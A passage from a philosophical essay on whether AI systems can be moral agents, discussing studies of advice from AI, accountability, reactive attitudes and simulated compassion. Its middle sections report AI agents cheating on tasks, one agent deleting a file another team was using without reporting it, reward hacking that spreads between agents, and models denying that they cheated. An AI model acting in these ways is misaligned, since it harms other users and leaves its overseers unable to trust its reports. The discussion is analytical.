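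Labels do affect how people regard the source of advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gave participants identical moral advice, attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. Participants who followed advice that came with an argument rated ChatGPT lower than the moral advisor for moral authority (2.79 against 3.19, on a scale from 0 to 6), but they found the same advice more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it (4.31 against 3.79). A 2025 study by Dorigoni and Giardino found that people rate the same emotionally supportive message as less sincere once they learn that an AI wrote it.

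People may rate an adviser highly without acting on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with an adviser and judged language models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. But donations were about the same with either kind of adviser, or with none.

People are also more reluctant to let a machine make the decision. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave the choice to a human driver when someone had to die in a crash. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people accept AI more readily for enforcing moral rules than for making moral decisions. Participants who considered enforcement were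 more likely to mention that AI has no ulterior motives (35%, compared with 18% of those who considered decisions). Schopenhauer would also have seen the appeal of this lack of egoism.

All these ratings measure the quality of an answer or people's attitudes to its source. A book could contain the same answers and earn the same ratings without being a moral agent. Better evidence of moral agency would come from what a system does when it has a job to finish.

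### How often do AI agents cheat?

In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched a public record of such evidence, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The rates are rough estimates. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

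A company can use these figures to decide which model to trust with its files, but not to determine which models are moral agents. A moral agent can behave badly, as card sharps do, and a padlock never cheats anyone but isn't a moral agent. Knowing why a model leaves the other team's file alone would be more informative. If it deletes the file only when nobody is using it, it is at least responding to the fact that matters.

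A low rate of cheating may also depend on how other agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% of agents cheated. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar count a being as acting from principle only if its commitment holds when circumstances change, and these agents would fail that test. Many people would fail it too, since employees also copy dishonest colleagues, but people remain moral agents because we can hold them responsible for giving in.

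### Moral agency without a mind

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent does not need a mind. On their account, an agent is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (it can learn from experience to change the rules it follows). It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. In one of their examples, an agent in a hospital kills a patient and another cures her. An observer who sees only their behaviour can tell that both actions matter morally without knowing which agent, if either, is human.

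Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of a good or bad action, while responsibility requires intentions and other mental states. They compare machines to a search-and-rescue dog, which we praise for finding people in the rubble but don't hold responsible as we would a firefighter. If a program does harm, people can correct it, disconnect it or delete it.

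Floridi and Sanders have shown that it is useful to call a larger group of things "moral agents", because this lets us describe harm that software does when no person intended it. But most philosophers think a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, and Floridi and Sanders haven't shown that a mindless machine can. A rescue dog may do good without acting for a moral reason, if it searches because it has learned to enjoy the game and has no idea that a life is at stake.

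Misselhorn (2022) sets a higher standard in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*. A functional moral agent must recognise which features of a situation are morally relevant and respond to them appropriately. Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only because honesty is good for business, falls short because he responds to profit instead of those features. A machine that meets the standard does better than the shopkeeper, though it does not act from duty in Kant's full sense. It feels neither compassion nor guilt, and it reproduces the functions of emotion only as far as engineers can model them.

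Misselhorn holds that such a machine is not responsible for its actions, because it lacks consciousness, free will and intentionality. A machine can therefore be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does, although adult humans are normally both.

Misselhorn also thinks that a machine has this status only because people interpret it in a certain way. Suppose a chatbot can recognise when someone is in a mental crisis and offer help. On this view, if humanity died out while the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, since nobody would be left to treat it as one, though the last surviving human would still have been a full moral agent. This seems to make the chatbot's status depend too much on interpretation. A smoke alarm in an empty house can still detect smoke. If researchers found internal states that made the chatbot respond to signs of distress, as they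 have found states in Claude that affect whether it cheats, those states would exist whether or not anyone interpreted them.

### Does moral authority need a life?

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, rejects the idea that a machine could be even a good moral adviser. In the paper's example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car crash. With intensive treatment he would probably live another ten years, with a reduced quality of life. Without it he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on ethics journals, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Sparrow considers this a caricature of moral thinking. It is fine to use an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, because it doesn't matter who does the sum. But the decision about his father is Adam's to make, and he is the one who will feel remorse if it was wrong.

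Sparrow borrows the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that moral advice depends partly on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound when it comes from someone who has lived through a similar choice, and banal when printed on a tea towel. That person's life shows that they know what is at stake, and their face and voice show that they are serious and compassionate. A machine has no such life or face, so Sparrow thinks that we could never tell a wise machine from a foolish one, and that the words "wise" and "foolish" don't apply to machines.

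In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes the example. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide and time is running out, so he asks Hal which choice best fits his values and his father's. He knows that he will have to live with the result. This Adam seems much less foolish. Gogoshin adds that a person might take the message on a tea towel to heart without knowing anything about its author.

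This is a good defence of Hal as an adviser, but Hal mostly reflects Adam's values back to him, and Gogoshin admits that Hal may have none of its own. The studies of advice also support Sparrow on one point, because people gave the same words less moral authority when they thought ChatGPT had written them. But the studies raise a problem for him too, because most readers of The Ethicist know little about Appiah's life and never see his face, yet they find his advice useful. Some advice, such as how to forgive a dying parent, probably does need to come from someone who has lived a life, but advice about who should pay for a broken fence does not.

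Sparrow objects that machines cannot be moral agents because no decision is ever a decision for the machine, and we cannot make sense of the idea that guilt might blight its life or that forgiveness might transform it. Gogoshin replies that people need remorse partly because they are weak, impulsive and selfish, and often fail to do what they know is right. A machine might find it easier to do what it judges to be right, and might perhaps be moved by what matters morally without being capable of remorse. That would make it well behaved, but it would not settle whether the machine could answer for a mistake.

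### Judging by appearances

According to Sparrow, we normally see a friend's grief in her face rather than infer it from her tears. We doubt it only for some special reason, such as that she is on stage. With a machine, no amount of output could remove the doubt about whether it has the feelings it displays.

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that robots that merely followed rules would be "psychopathic" and dangerous, because they would lack the emotions that full moral agency requires. But he thought engineers might one day build robots that learned to *appear* to have emotions and to be fully moral. In his view, this would be less deceptive than it seems, since people also rely on appearances with each other, having no direct access to each other's minds.

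The comparison with psychopathic people is misleading, because a robot that follows rules need not share their selfishness. Coeckelbergh is right that we judge people by appearances, but those appearances are usually good evidence. A man who looks ashamed of having shouted at his daughter is less likely to do it again. A robot's look of shame may have no connection with what it does next, in which case people would trust the robot more even though it was no more trustworthy.

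Engineers could restore the connection between the robot's expression and its behaviour by letting it look troubled only when it had detected a mistake and was changing its plans. People could then learn something true about what it was doing from its face, even if it felt nothing.

### Resentment, gratitude and guilt

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson explained responsibility through the feelings people have about how others treat them. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I have reason to resent him only in the second case. Resentment is a response to another person's ill will or indifference, and gratitude is a response to good will. We also feel indignation when people wrong others, and guilt when we do wrong ourselves. Strawson called all of these *reactive attitudes*.

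We give up resentment for two kinds of reason. One is that the person meant no harm, perhaps because he didn't see my hand or someone pushed him. I could still resent him on another occasion. The other is that he is, for example, a small child or severely mentally ill. In that case we take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We can take this attitude towards anyone for a while, as a tired teacher may towards a difficult class, but Strawson thought we could hardly live that way all the time.

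Strawson hoped to show that we can hold people responsible without first proving that their choices are free from natural causes. This helps the case for holding machines responsible, since their design and training determine what they do. But his account also makes emotion central to responsibility, because people who hold each other responsible are open to one another's resentment and gratitude, and can feel guilt.

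Suppose the care robot calls the doctor against a patient's wishes because it has given those wishes no weight, and she is furious. Her anger does not prove that the robot is responsible, since people also get angry at printers. But she has more reason to be angry at the robot than at a printer, because the robot was able to consider her wishes and disregarded them, which is at least something like indifference.

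A similar question is whether she should be grateful to the robot. It gives up no sleep by keeping her company all night, but gratitude doesn't require sacrifice, since we also thank friends who enjoyed helping us. It depends on whether the robot aimed at her good for her own sake. Engineers could perhaps give it that aim, but many people would find it hard to be grateful for good will that nobody feels.

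The philosopher Gary Watson suggested in 1987 that blame is a form of communication, so it makes sense only if the one being blamed can understand it. A language model can process a complaint, explain what it did and act differently for the rest of the conversation. So if blame requires only an intelligible answer, a machine might be able to give one.

But people who blame someone usually want him to feel bad about what he did, not just explain it. Andreas Brekke Carlsson argued in 2017 that to be blameworthy *is* to deserve to feel guilty, and that guilt is necessarily painful. If Carlsson is right, it is hard to see how a machine that cannot suffer could be blameworthy. This is a much better argument for the necessity claim than most of those about judgement, because it explains why the feeling itself matters and why a substitute with the same function would not be enough.

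One reply is that a person who is incapable of guilt may still deserve to feel it, just as a bankrupt person may owe money they will never be able to repay. This is plausible for a swindler who has never felt guilt, since he can still suffer in other ways, but less plausible for a machine that cannot feel anything and so cannot be punished.

Another reply is that guilt matters because of what it leads people to do. A guilty person admits the wrong, apologises, makes amends and tries to change, and a machine might do all this without pain. Current models do not reliably even admit the wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Better training might correct this, but it would not satisfy a victim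 who wants the wrongdoer to feel sorry.

David Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) distinguishes being *answerable* from being *accountable*. People are answerable if others can ask for the reasons behind their judgements and criticise those reasons. They are accountable if they are fitting targets of anger when they fail to show others proper regard, and Shoemaker thinks this requires a capacity for empathy. An unfeeling machine could become answerable if its explanations were true and criticism could change its conduct, but it would have more trouble becoming accountable.

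It can make sense to blame a machine that feels no guilt, if the aim is to protest or to get it to correct itself, but it makes no sense to demand that it suffer for what it did. Feeling may not be necessary if a moral agent only has to be answerable. The argument from emotion is much stronger if a moral agent also has to be accountable.

When a company responds to a complaint by retraining its model, it takes the objective attitude toward the model. This alone does not permanently exclude the model from moral agency, because parents also train their children. Strawson noted that parents gradually move from managing a child to treating the child as responsible, as the child becomes capable of the reactive attitudes. A model would have to make similar progress, and nobody yet knows whether more training could produce it.

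### Who answers for an unfeeling machine?

If a machine cannot answer for what it does, people have to, and it isn't always clear which people. Misselhorn discusses Robert Sparrow's earlier argument that autonomous weapons can create a *responsibility gap*. A weapon might kill civilians although nobody programmed it to, could have foreseen it or controlled the weapon once it had started. Sparrow argues that no one would then be responsible, and that using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

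Ronald Arkin's design for military robots includes a "responsibility advisor" to close the gap. Before a mission, it tells the operators that they are morally responsible and asks them to accept this responsibility by entering their names and duty numbers. An operator can stop an attack at any time. Misselhorn doubts that this is enough. Few people can watch a screen for hours and then step in within seconds, and the operator may know only what the system reports. Signing does not give an operator the knowledge or control that responsibility requires. It also seems unfair to put all the blame on the operator and none on the programmers.

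In the 2021 paper, Sparrow says instead that the designers or users become responsible for whatever the machine does, even in situations they could not anticipate. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI where the stakes are high. The rule is harsh, but a company has more reason to test its care robot first if it must answer for the robot's mistakes than if it could blame the robot.

### Is simulated compassion a deception?

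A machine that comforts people without feeling anything may mislead them even if the comfort does them good. In *The compassion illusion*, Ajeesh and Joseph (2025) argue that when a system recognises people's emotions, they mistakenly believe it shares them. For example, a lonely man takes a chatbot's statement that it is sorry he feels this way for real concern. They fear that he will then lose patience with friends, who are sometimes tired or clumsy, and see less of them. Their article is an opinion piece, and the effects it predicts will differ from person to person. A chatbot might also give a shy man the confidence to ring somebody.

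Sparrow made a related objection to robot pets in 2002. He argued that owners can benefit much from such a pet only if they delude themselves about what it is, and that this delusion is bad for them even if they are happier. The experiments on compassionate replies count somewhat against this, because readers preferred GPT-4's replies even when they knew an AI had written them. People also cry at films without believing that anyone has died. But the readers in the experiments were not in distress, and someone who is may find it harder to remember that nobody is behind the replies.

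Human carers also show more warmth than they feel. A nurse who has worked for eleven hours may speak kindly to a patient while thinking mainly about sleep. We rarely call this deception, because the patient is right about most of what matters to him. She will come if he rings, and she would be sorry if she let him down. A robot might come just as reliably, but if it feels nothing, it would not be sorry to let him down. It can avoid misleading him by promising only what it will do, such as telling the doctor and checking on him again in an hour.

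In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, people chose the AI's advice more often when they did not know its source, so a company that wants people to take the advice has a motive to hide that it came from an AI. The researchers suggest that organisations might let people consider the arguments before telling them the source, but admit this raises questions about manipulation. Ajeesh and Joseph want emotional AI to state clearly that it is artificial and to ask users occasionally whether they would like to talk to a friend or a counsellor.

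Neither measure helps much when a woman with dementia believes her robot loves her. If her family tell her the truth, she may be upset and then forget it by evening. They could reasonably decide to stop correcting her, but they would still have to make sure that somebody who does love her visits.
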